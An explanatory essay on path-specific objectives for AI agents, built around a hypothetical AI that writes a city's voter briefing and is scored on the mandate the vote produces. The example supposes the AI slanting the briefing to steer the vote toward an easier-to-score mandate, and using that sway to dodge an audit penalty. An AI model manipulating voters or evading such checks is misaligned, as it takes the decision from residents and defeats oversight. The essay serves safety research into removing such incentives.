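# Path-specific objectives that ignore an AI's influence on votes and deliberations

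## An AI scored on a vote that it can sway

A path-specific objective scores an AI system on some effects of its actions and leaves out others, depending on the causal route by which each effect reaches the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes such objectives for systems that could raise their scores by manipulating people. One of its examples is a content recommender that makes its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have.

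Suppose that a group votes on what an AI system should do, and the operator then scores the system on how well it carries out the decision. If the system also acts before the vote, e.g. by summarising the options or answering voters' questions, its conduct affects the result. If one result is easier to score well on than another, the system has a reason to steer the vote towards it. A path-specific objective is meant to remove that reason by scoring the system as if the vote had come out as it would have without the system's influence.

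### Votes as a source of instructions

Some computer scientists, political theorists and AI companies support letting the public instruct AI systems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply to the whole life of an AI system social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Stakeholders would have a say in whether to build the system, its training objectives and the principles that guide its behaviour in use. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced systems develop.

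*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) lists two trials: Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which tested principles written by the public against principles written by the developer, and an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams across twelve countries to explore ways of involving the public. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, where their rankings differed from it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents each interview one person and then argue on that person's behalf in a group deliberation that produces a written policy.

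These schemes differ greatly in how strongly the public's verdict binds the AI. At OpenAI, staff reviewed the public's preferences and adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside, so a participant's ranking could affect a model's training only indirectly, after human review. The difficulty with steering becomes acute when the AI has some influence over the people who decide and their decision becomes the standard for scoring its later work. A mandate, as used here, is an instruction that people give the AI by voting and that is then used to score its work.

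### A city chooses between Roads and Buses

Suppose a city's residents vote on whether an AI system's transport mandate will be Roads or Buses. The AI first writes a briefing that goes to every voter, and after the vote it carries out the winning mandate. It scores 10 under Roads and 6 under Buses. The scores differ only because Roads is easier to score well on, since resurfaced streets are simple to count, while a good bus service depends on drivers, passengers and traffic. They don't measure which mandate would do the residents more good.

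The AI can write a neutral briefing or a slanted one. After a neutral briefing, Roads has a 0.3 chance of winning. After a slanted briefing the chance is 0.8, but the slanted version takes extra work, which costs the AI 0.5 points. The expected scores are:

- neutral briefing: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2
- slanted briefing: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 0.5 = 8.7

An AI that maximises its expected score will therefore slant the briefing, even though nobody has asked it to favour Roads and the score contains no reward for persuading anyone. Slanting adds 0.5 to the probability of a mandate worth 4 points more, which raises the expected score by 2 points, while the slanting itself subtracts 0.5 points. With the same figures for persuasion, slanting would stop raising the expected score only if the two mandates were within 1 point of each other.

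One briefing could raise the chance of a Roads win from 0.3 to 0.8, because a small change in the share of votes can change the chance of winning a lot. If a forecast of the Roads share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an extra 2.7 points of support would raise the chance by that much.

Whether an AI could deliver those 2.7 points depends a good deal on how it reaches the voters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic. The researchers measured support for a $1,500 monthly payment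 as a vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal. The open conversation moved that vote by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by about 1 point, too little to tell apart from no effect.

The result was weak partly because 40% of the quiet group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. An official briefing sent to every voter would have less of this problem, although many residents would presumably not read it. The 21-point effect probably overstates what a briefing could do. It comes from arguing against each participant's earlier view, whereas a briefing slanted towards Roads would also reach residents who already favour Roads, whose votes it could not gain. Even so, the city's AI needs only about an eighth of that effect.

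Conversations with a chatbot have also shifted attitudes on a real ballot measure, a Massachusetts initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment in which the shift was a double-digit amount on a scale from 0 to 100. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They caution that participants in such experiments do not face the competing messages of a real campaign, and a city referendum would have many of those.

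### The example as a causal model

The slanted briefing scores 1.5 points more than the neutral one. It gains 2 points through the vote and loses 0.5 through the cost of preparation. To discard the first effect and keep the second, a method needs an exact description of how each one affects the score.

A causal influence diagram can represent this situation. It is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the quantities that make up its score. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them to work out what an AI agent stands to gain by observing or influencing each part of its environment.

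The city's diagram has four nodes: the briefing, the vote, the cost and the score. The briefing is the decision, and the score is the utility node (the thing the agent maximises). Arrows run from the briefing to the vote and the cost, and from each of those to the score. No arrow points into the briefing, because the AI in this example learns nothing about the voters before it writes. If it first read an opinion poll, the diagram would need an arrow from the poll to the briefing. Carrying out the mandate is also a decision, but the example assumes that the AI always does this as well as it can. The vote therefore determines whether the AI earns 10 or 6, and the briefing is the only decision left to analyse.

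The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and from chance. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which all the chance is in background variables outside the diagram. Once those variables have values, the equations determine all the others.

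The city needs one background variable, the mood of the electorate, $E$, which takes each of the values 1 to 10 with equal probability. Write $B$ for the briefing, $V$ for the vote, $C$ for the cost and $U$ for the score. The equations are:

- $V$ = Roads if $B$ is neutral and $E \le 3$, or if $B$ is slanted and $E \le 8$; otherwise $V$ = Buses
- $C$ = 0 if $B$ is neutral, and 0.5 if $B$ is slanted
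- $U$ = 10 − $C$ if $V$ = Roads, and 6 − $C$ if $V$ = Buses

The briefing itself has no equation until the AI settles on a way of choosing it. Working through the ten moods gives every possible outcome:

| Mood of the electorate | Vote after a neutral briefing | Vote after a slanted briefing | Score, neutral | Score, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Roads | Roads | 10 | 9.5 |
| 4 to 8 | Buses | Roads | 6 | 9.5 |
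| 9 to 10 | Buses | Buses | 6 | 5.5 |

The last two columns average 7.2 and 8.7 over the ten moods, as before. The gain comes from moods 4 to 8, where the briefing decides the vote and slanting adds 3.5 points. In the other five moods, the vote is the same either way, and slanting lowers the AI's score by half a point.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. The notation do($V$ = Buses) means that the vote is set to Buses, whatever the briefing or the mood. The briefing then no longer affects the vote, and the neutral briefing scores 6 against 5.5 for the slanted one. Setting a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees Roads win after a neutral briefing can infer that the mood was 1, 2 or 3, whereas setting the vote to Roads leaves all ten mood values possible.

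A potential response is the value a variable would take under a given intervention, with the background variables held fixed. $V_{\text{neutral}}$ is the vote under do($B$ = neutral), and $V_{\text{slanted}}$ is the vote under do($B$ = slanted). In mood 5, $V_{\text{neutral}}$ is Buses and $V_{\text{slanted}}$ is Roads. The city sends out one briefing and holds one vote, so it observes only one of these potential responses and has to calculate the other from the model.

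That calculation relies on an assumption in the equations above that, in this city, a slanted briefing never makes Roads lose a vote it would have won after a neutral one. The odds alone don't establish this. Trials in many similar cities might show that Roads wins three times in ten after a neutral briefing and eight times in ten after a slanted one. But the same odds would hold if Roads won in moods 8 to 10 after a neutral briefing and in moods 1 to 8 after a slanted one. The slant would then backfire in moods 9 and 10, and a resident who asked how the vote would have gone without it would sometimes get a different answer.

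### Why penalising bad influence is hard

Penalizing the AI for slanting requires a way to tell which briefings are slanted. The example labels its two briefings in advance, so any penalty above 1.5 points makes the neutral one the better choice. Slant is harder to identify in a real, unlabelled briefing, which can sway readers through emphasis, order or length without containing a false sentence. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations among AI agents that represented simulated people, and the final policy came out closer to a person's wishes when that person's agent had instructions to write longer messages or when it spoke later. Penalizing all influence would be too broad, since a briefing that gave residents the true running costs of a bus network would also change votes, and most people would want it to.

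The designer therefore has to separate good influence from bad. One way is to judge influence by the votes or opinions it leads to, but then someone must write down which of those are right. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the equivalent job for a recommender system, listing the preferences its users ought to have. They call it an "unenviable task" and say that political beliefs plausibly pose the same problem. The objection is stronger for a vote, because the city is holding the vote so that the residents decide, not a designer. A designer who guesses wrong can also do harm. If the designer assumes that Buses is the right answer and adds a bonus of 8 points for it, the mandates are worth 10 and 14, and the AI now gains from a briefing slanted the other way.

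What the residents wanted before the AI said anything may not be a safer standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with an AI system, so the system helps to produce the signals that its training treats as the target. A resident who had never thought about bus lanes until the briefing arrived may have had no earlier opinion to protect.

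The other approach judges how people change their minds, whatever opinions they end up with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. For the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policy with one of six language models or had a conversation about an unrelated subject. The researchers then compared the resulting changes of opinion on 65 policy proposals with the changes in earlier deliberative polls. Across the proposals, the conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

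This is good evidence that one can assess an AI's influence without first choosing the correct policy, but it is a much weaker basis for a fine. Hewitt and colleagues do not recommend the benchmark as a training target, since a model could produce the same average shift by quite different means. The match was also incomplete, because opinions drew closer together in the deliberative polls but the researchers found no such narrowing after conversations with the models. And the city would have to hold a deliberative poll on Roads and Buses before it could grade the briefing. By then it would already have a considered public judgement from a sample of its residents, so it would need the AI's help less.

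Farquhar and colleagues instead change the score so that the AI gains nothing by influencing opinions, without specifying which opinions are right. In the city's case, a swayed vote would earn no extra points, but the slanted briefing would still lower the score by half a point. Can a designer remove the vote from the score and still count the rest of what the AI does? And if the AI's useful work, such as informing voters, has value only through the vote, what does the city lose when the score ignores the vote?

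## Why a vote counts as delicate state

The city's AI slants its briefing because the vote decides how much reward it can get. Removing the AI's gain from influencing the vote makes sense only if that gain exists and the designer could not do better by rewarding the right vote. Everitt and colleagues define this gain and give a test for it. Farquhar and colleagues describe when a designer should remove the AI's reason to influence a part of the world instead of trying to reward that part correctly. They call such a part delicate.

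### What the AI stands to gain from the vote

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a better score. To make this exact, Everitt and colleagues start from an agent that makes one decision and follows an optimal policy, i.e. a rule for choosing that earns the highest possible expected score. They then give one variable, $X$, the value it would have had under some other decision, $d$, and leave the rest of the agent's effects alone. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, this replacement changes the expected score:

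$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}\,]$$

The right side is the ordinary expected score. On the left side, $X_d$ is the potential response of $X$ to the decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score when $X$ takes that value. $\mathbf{pa}$ is whatever the agent observes before it decides, which is nothing in the city.

The only optimal policy for the city's AI is to slant the briefing, which scores 8.7. Suppose the vote went as it would have after the neutral briefing, but the half-point penalty for slanting still applied. Roads would then win in three moods out of ten, and the expected score would be 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.7 × 5.5 = 6.7. The AI has an instrumental control incentive over the vote because slanting gains it 2 points through the vote.

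Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive reading of the definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts only through the variable in question and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the choice made with the first copy affects the score. The city's AI would pick "slanted" for the copy that reaches the voters and "neutral" for the copy that determines the cost, and would score 9.2. Both choices affect the score, so the AI also has an instrumental control incentive over the cost. This second incentive is harmless because the city is happy for the AI to save effort.

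A designer can often check for the incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the score. A diagram admits the incentive if at least one set of equations fitting the diagram produces it.

The proof starts with the case where no path leads from the decision through $X$ to the score. Then either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the score, so giving $X$ the value it would have under a different decision leaves the score unchanged, and there is no incentive. If such a path does exist, one can choose equations in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The agent then chooses 1 and scores 1, but it would score 0 if $X$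 took the value it has when the decision is 0.

The vote passes the test because the city's diagram has a path from the briefing to the vote to the score. The AI would also do very well if the electorate's mood were always 1, but the mood fails the test because no arrow leads to it from the briefing. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier definition for ignoring this difference. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it cannot make that happen.

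The test rules out the incentive when the path is missing, but when the path is present, the diagram alone cannot show whether the incentive is strong, weak or absent. Suppose that a Buses mandate were worth 9.5 points to the AI instead of 6. The neutral briefing would then score 9.65 and the slanted one 9.4, so the AI would write the neutral one. It would still have an instrumental control incentive, because its score would rise by 0.25 to 9.9 if it wrote the neutral briefing but the vote were set as it would be after a slanted one. The AI would not slant the briefing to get that gain, because slanting would itself lower its score by 0.5.

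Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the test to an agent that makes several decisions. One holds the agent's conduct fixed in all but one of them, and the other treats its whole policy as a single decision. The city example uses the first, and the result depends on how well the AI is assumed to carry out each mandate. If the AI would do the roadworks so badly that Roads also earned it only 6, it would have nothing to gain from the vote.

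Researchers also use the test to check training methods in advance. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to optimise each step for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, ignoring later rewards. It uses the path test to show that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state and current rewards but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one over all of them. The equivalent in the city would be to settle the briefing's score before the vote, so that no path could lead from the vote to that score.

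### Influence, intention and side effects

An agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to do so. If the city gave the AI the same score for either mandate, the AI's briefing would still sway voters, but the AI would have no incentive to influence the vote because the result would not affect its score.

Intention is closer to the incentive, and people often treat the two as the same. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by a different replacement. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been at least as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the city's AI were guaranteed the vote that slanting would bring, the neutral briefing would score 9.2 and the slanted one 8.7. The AI would then have no reason to slant, so it slants in order to change the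 vote. It intends a Roads win only in moods 4 to 8, because Roads would have won anyway in moods 1 to 3 and the definition excludes outcomes that the agent could not affect.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to the score. An AI can still have one without the other. In the version where Buses is worth 9.5, the AI has an incentive over the vote, but it writes the neutral briefing to save effort and intends nothing about the result. Intention also depends on what the agent believes, so an AI that wrongly thought readers ignored slant could have the incentive without the intention.

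Because an AI's beliefs are hard to read, Ward and colleagues propose testing its behaviour by fixing the outcome and seeing whether the AI changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4. When a user feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user help. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this would mean that the model had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive.

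*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which also covers predictable side effects. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test requires only that the variable and the score both lie downstream of the decision, so the variable need not be on a path from the decision to the score.

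Suppose the city scored the AI on how long residents spent reading the briefing instead of on the mandate. If the slanted briefing were livelier and earned one point more for reading time, the AI would still slant it, since the extra work subtracts only half a point. The vote would no longer affect the score, so the AI would have no instrumental control incentive over the vote and no intention to change it. But the slant would still make Roads win in moods 4 to 8, so the AI would have what Carey calls an impact incentive over the vote.

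The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A designer who wants to limit every effect on the vote can penalise the AI whenever the result departs from a baseline. Carey points out that this penalty makes the AI's score depend on the result, which creates an instrumental control incentive to hold the result in place. The city's AI would then gain by keeping residents from changing their minds, even when they had good reasons unrelated to the briefing. A path-specific objective gives the AI no reason to push the vote in any direction, and it does not penalise side effects. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, describe this as the difference between trying not to influence something and not trying to influence it.

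### Why nobody should write a reward for the vote

Farquhar and colleagues call a state delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. If the city could specify a good reward for the vote, it would not need to make the AI ignore the vote. Leaving the vote out of the scoring formula does not help, because even if the city scored the AI only on kilometres resurfaced and buses on time, the vote would still affect the score by deciding which of those the AI has to deliver.

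The paper lists five things that can make a state subtle, and any one of them is enough. One is that the possible values are *not ordered*, meaning either that they have no well-defined ethical ranking or that it would be unethical to write one into a system. Roads and Buses probably have some ranking, since a transport economist could compare them by travel time or air quality. But the concern about writing a ranking into a system fits a vote much better, since the city asked its residents to settle the question.

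A ranking may also be *vague*, meaning it exists but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. The 8-point bonus for Buses, which made the AI slant the other way, is an example. A city could try to learn the ranking from residents' feedback instead of guessing, but that feedback would be a second poll, which the AI might also sway.

A reward is *unenforceable* if the state it is meant to protect can switch it off. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that alters the physical machinery that computes its reward. A vote on a mandate has a similar weakness, because it sets the standard for the AI's later score. Suppose the Buses mandate comes with an audit that fines the AI 3 points for a slanted briefing, and the Roads mandate has no audit. If the fine applied under both mandates, slanting would score 5.7, compared with 7.2 for not slanting, and the AI would stop. But the fine applies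 only if Buses wins, which happens two times in ten after a slanted briefing. The expected fine is therefore 0.6 points, and slanting still scores 8.1. The AI's influence on the vote helps it escape the penalty for that influence. An opinion poll that didn't affect the score would not have this problem.

A reward may be *illegal* even if it is clear and enforceable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an asset's market price, where deliberate influence may count as market manipulation. This is the least certain of the five for a vote, because a rule against rewarding a public system for campaigning for one side would depend on the country and on whether the vote was a city referendum, a shareholders' meeting or a show of hands in a housing association.

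The last reason is *structural*. A designer may choose not to reward an agent for some state because another party is responsible for it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. This reason fits the city best, because the city has residents choose the mandate and the AI carry it out. The reason would hold even if everyone agreed that Buses was the better policy and a designer could write that down without error.

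### Manipulable and stable

The persuasion experiments described earlier support the claim that a vote is manipulable, but the claim also depends on how close the contest is. An extra 2.7 points of support lifts Roads from a 0.3 to a 0.8 chance of winning. If forecasters instead expected Roads to get 40% of the vote, with the same uncertainty, those 2.7 points would leave its chance well below one in a thousand. Residents would be just as easy to persuade, but persuading them would have almost no effect on the mandate.

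Deliberate influence on a vote does harm even though nobody should rank the vote's results, because the harm doesn't depend on which option wins. In moods 4 to 8, the residents get a mandate that they would have rejected after a neutral briefing, and that is a loss of self-government whichever option is better. This reasoning makes the substantial assumption that the vote after a neutral briefing is the residents' own choice. If the briefing left out something important, the vote that followed it has a weaker claim to be their own choice.

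Removing the incentive protects a delicate state only if the state is also stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues use a puzzle box as an example of something both manipulable and stable. It opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also compare stability with safety in computer security. Making users type out a phrase before they delete a code repository prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, while a secret password guards against both. Their method suits systems that withstand accidents but not attacks.

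They conjecture that political beliefs are fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. Beliefs that already withstand such competition should also withstand influence that nobody has aimed at them. But they say that proving a system stable is an open problem. However many harmless examples we list, a single case of ordinary behaviour with bad results would show that the state is unstable. Carey likewise treats the question as open.

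The conjecture is plausible for long-held loyalties in a contested national election, but much less convincing for the city, where some residents may have no settled view on the mandate. Stable opinions would not guarantee a stable result. On the same forecast as before, an accidental shift of 1 point towards Roads increases Roads' chance of winning from 0.3 to about 0.49. Such an accident could just as easily favour Buses, and it would not reliably favour whatever the AI scores best on. That is an important improvement on deliberate slant, but the mandate could still depend on wording that nobody thought about.

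### What the argument for ignoring votes assumes

The argument for scoring an AI as if it had not influenced the vote has seven premises:

1. The AI's actions affect the vote, the vote affects its score, and the designer's diagram shows this correctly.
2. The AI responds to its score, so that removing the gain changes what it does.
3. Nobody can write, or should write, a good reward for the vote itself.
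4. Deliberate influence on the vote would do harm.
5. Influence that the AI has no reason to exert would do little harm.
6. The designer can separate the vote from the effects that the score should still count.
7. The work that the city wants from the AI has value that does not depend on changing the vote.

The diagram is easy to get wrong. Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, of a program that learns an estimate of the reward for each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows an agent pursuing reward, the program has a control incentive over the future states that lead to reward. If the same program is drawn only as a function that picks the highest estimate, those states become side effects and the diagram shows no such incentive. Suppose that the city's AI looked up the average past score of each style of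 briefing and found 8.7 for slanted and 7.2 for neutral. A diagram that ran from the briefing straight to the table of averages would show no incentive over the vote, but the AI would still choose the slanted briefing. The designer therefore has to include the process that produced the averages.

The second premise concerns training. An instrumental control incentive depends on which policies score best, but training can produce an AI that aims at something else. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, an AI that had learned to slant briefings under an ordinary score might keep doing so for a while after the city removed the reward for it. Conversely, a weak AI might never discover that slanting raises its score, and then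 removing the incentive would change nothing.

Separating the vote from everything else takes moral judgement as well as technical skill. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding which parts of the world are delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and that it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. In their simulation of a content recommender, they treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build users' loyalty, because they considered it fine to win loyalty through good service. A city would face a similar choice if it wanted its AI to earn residents' trust, because residents who trust the briefing more will also give it more weight when they vote.

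The last premise holds for roadworks and bus services, which benefit residents whether or not the AI helped choose them. It is much harder to defend for the briefing. A city pays for a briefing so that residents can vote with better information, and there would be little reason to write one if it couldn't change anyone's vote.

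## How the path-specific objective is computed

To score the briefing without rewarding its influence on the vote, the city has to calculate what would happen if the AI sent a slanted briefing but residents voted as they would have after a neutral one. These two things never happen together, but a designer can combine them in a structural causal model by putting the slanted briefing into the equation for the cost and the neutral one into the equation for the vote.

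Carey and colleagues explain this kind of combination with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Putting it online affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. With a causal model, one can calculate the results students would get if the lecture stayed offline but they attended as if it were online. This is a nested potential response, because one hypothetical value (attendance) is used to calculate another (the test result). The city needs $U_{\text{slanted},\,V_{\text{neutral}}}$, the AI's score when it slants the briefing but the vote is $V_{\text{neutral}}$.

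### Effects along chosen paths

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave a general way to isolate the part of an effect that travels along chosen causal paths. One example is job discrimination. In a 1996 case, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. An applicant's sex or race may also affect their qualifications, so "everything else" has to include the qualifications they would have had without the change in sex or race. Pearl calls the effect measured this way the natural direct effect.

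Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway is different from holding it at a value that someone picks. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, which works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. If a doctor gives the drug but holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If the doctor instead prescribes aspirin regardless of the patient's habits, the drug works.

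Most diagrams have more than one path to deal with, so Pearl's general definition works arrow by arrow. Let $a$ be the action under evaluation and $\bar a$ the default action. From the full graph $G$, the designer keeps a set of arrows $G'$ and cuts the rest. Each variable $X_i$ has an equation $f_i$, which gives its value from its direct causes and from chance, $\varepsilon$. Some of those causes, $\mathbf{pa}_i(G')$, reach $X_i$ along arrows that the designer keeps. The others, $\mathbf{pa}_i(\text{cut})$, reach it along arrows that the designer cuts. Pearl's new equation for $X_i$ is:

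$$\bar f_i = f_i\big(\mathbf{pa}_i(G'),\ \mathbf{pa}_i(\text{cut})_{\bar a},\ \varepsilon\big)$$

The subscript $\bar a$ means that a cause on a cut arrow enters the equation with the value it would have had under the default action, given the same chance events. A cause on a kept arrow enters with the value it now has. The path-specific effect of $a$ on an outcome $Y$ is the difference that $a$ makes when all the variables follow these new equations:

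$$\mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a,\bar a;Y,\varepsilon) = \bar Y_{a}(\varepsilon) - \bar Y_{\bar a}(\varepsilon)$$

Under the new equations, $\bar Y_a$ is the outcome of action $a$, and $\bar Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome of the default action $\bar a$. The second term equals the ordinary outcome of the default action, because cutting the arrows doesn't change the values they supply when the AI takes that action.

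In the city's diagram, the designer cuts only the arrow from the briefing to the vote. The vote equation then always receives "neutral", so Roads wins in moods 1 to 3 and Buses wins in the rest, whatever the AI writes. The cost equation still uses the actual briefing, and the score equation uses the actual cost and the default vote.

Pearl cuts arrows instead of fixing whole variables because one variable may have to take two values at once. Suppose the briefing also affects how much residents trust the AI, and trust affects both the vote and how willingly residents put up with roadworks. The city might want to count trust's effect on tolerance of roadworks but not its effect on the vote. It would then use the trust that follows the actual briefing in the equation for the score, and the trust that would have followed a neutral briefing in the equation for the vote.

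Such an effect can also guide the choice of an action. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Nabi and colleagues, who looked for the antiretroviral therapy that would most improve a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. Therapies can differ in their direct effect and in how faithfully patients take them. To leave out the second difference, the rule picks the treatment $a$ with the highest value, after subtracting any cost, of

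$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(a,\ M_{-1}(a),\ M_1(a_0)) \mid X\,]$$

$Y$ is the CD4 count, and $X$ is what the doctor knows about the patient. $M_1$ is how faithfully the patient takes the drugs, held at what it would be under a reference treatment $a_0$. $M_{-1}$ is all the other intermediate variables, which respond to the treatment the patient actually gets. Replacing $M_1$ with the vote and $a_0$ with the neutral briefing gives the city's formula. In both cases the rule ignores a real consequence of the action, so it doesn't favor a drug for being easier to keep taking, for example.

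### The definition and the proof

Farquhar and colleagues apply Pearl's effect to an agent that acts over several time steps. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part, $\mathbf{Z}$, and a robust part, $\mathbf{S}$, which covers everything that designers are content for the agent to influence. In the city, $\mathbf{Z}$ is the vote and $\mathbf{S}$ would include the roads, the buses and the budget. The path-specific objective for one action is:

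$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a,\bar a;\ \mathcal{U},\varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}$$

The left side is the score the agent receives for action $a$. On the right, $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward over all time steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model of the environment, and $\pi$ is a policy the designer supplies for the agent's later decisions. The score is the path-specific effect of $a$ on total reward along the arrows in $G'$, compared with the default action $\bar a$.

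Their Proposition 1 turns this into a much simpler calculation. If $G'$ leaves out every arrow by which the agent's action could reach the delicate state, then, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\varepsilon)$$

The right side is the ordinary total reward when the agent takes action $a$, follows $\pi$ afterwards, and the delicate state is $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, its value under the default action. The proposition also says that the graph $G'$ admits no instrumental control incentive over $\mathbf{Z}$. The proof goes as follows:

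1. Fill in the agent's later decisions with $\pi$, so that only the present decision remains open.
2. From the present step onwards, cut every arrow that runs into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state. No directed path now leads from the decision to $\mathbf{Z}$, so by the path test the graph admits no instrumental control incentive over it.
3. Apply Pearl's definition. Each cut arrow supplies its default value, and the action has no other way to reach $\mathbf{Z}$. The delicate state therefore takes the value $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
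4. Let every other variable follow its usual equation, using the actual action, and using $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ wherever the equation calls for the delicate state. The total reward is then $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}$.
5. Pearl's effect subtracts the reward of the default action. That amount is the same for every action $a$, so leaving it out doesn't change which action scores best.

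The second step cuts the arrows from the robust state as well as those from the action, because the action can also affect the delicate state indirectly, through the robust state. If the briefing changed what the local newspaper printed, and the newspaper changed votes, then cutting only the arrow from the briefing to the vote would still leave the AI a reason to tailor the briefing to the newspaper. Arrows that leave the delicate state remain in place. The vote therefore still determines which work earns points, but the calculation uses the default vote.

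The proof covers the original graph only indirectly. In the real city, the briefing still sways voters and the vote still decides the mandate. But an agent trained on the new score is optimal for the cut graph, so Farquhar and colleagues analyze its incentives in that graph. Carey describes the agent's task more intuitively as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable when it chooses. The agent does not need to believe this. It could know exactly how many votes a slanted briefing would win, but winning them would not raise its score.

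### Roads, Buses and the default vote

With the neutral briefing as the default action, the city's AI gets these scores:

| Mood of the electorate | Default vote | Score, neutral | Score, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Roads | 10 | 9.5 |
| 4 to 10 | Buses | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average over ten moods | | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Slanting now lowers the score by half a point in every mood, so an AI that maximises this score writes the neutral briefing. Under the ordinary score, slanting scored 8.7 and the neutral briefing 7.2. We used the same figure of 6.7 earlier to show the instrumental control incentive. It appears again because Farquhar and colleagues replace the vote in the same way when they calculate the score as when they define the incentive.

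Subtracting the default action's 7.2 points gives path-specific effects of 0 for the neutral briefing and −0.5 for the slanted one. Without the half-point loss from slanting, both briefings would score 7.2, and the AI would have no reason either to slant or to avoid slanting.

In this example, the designer could also reach 6.7 by taking 8.7 and subtracting the 2 points that the AI gains through the vote. This shortcut fails when the effects of the briefing interact, as they do under the earlier audit, which fines the AI 3 points for slanting only if Buses wins. With that audit, slanting has an ordinary score of 8.1. Under the default vote, Buses wins in seven moods out of ten whatever the AI writes, so the expected fine rises from 0.6 to 2.1 points and slanting scores 4.6. The shortcut would give 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, which is too high because it ignores the fines that the AI avoided by swaying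 the vote.

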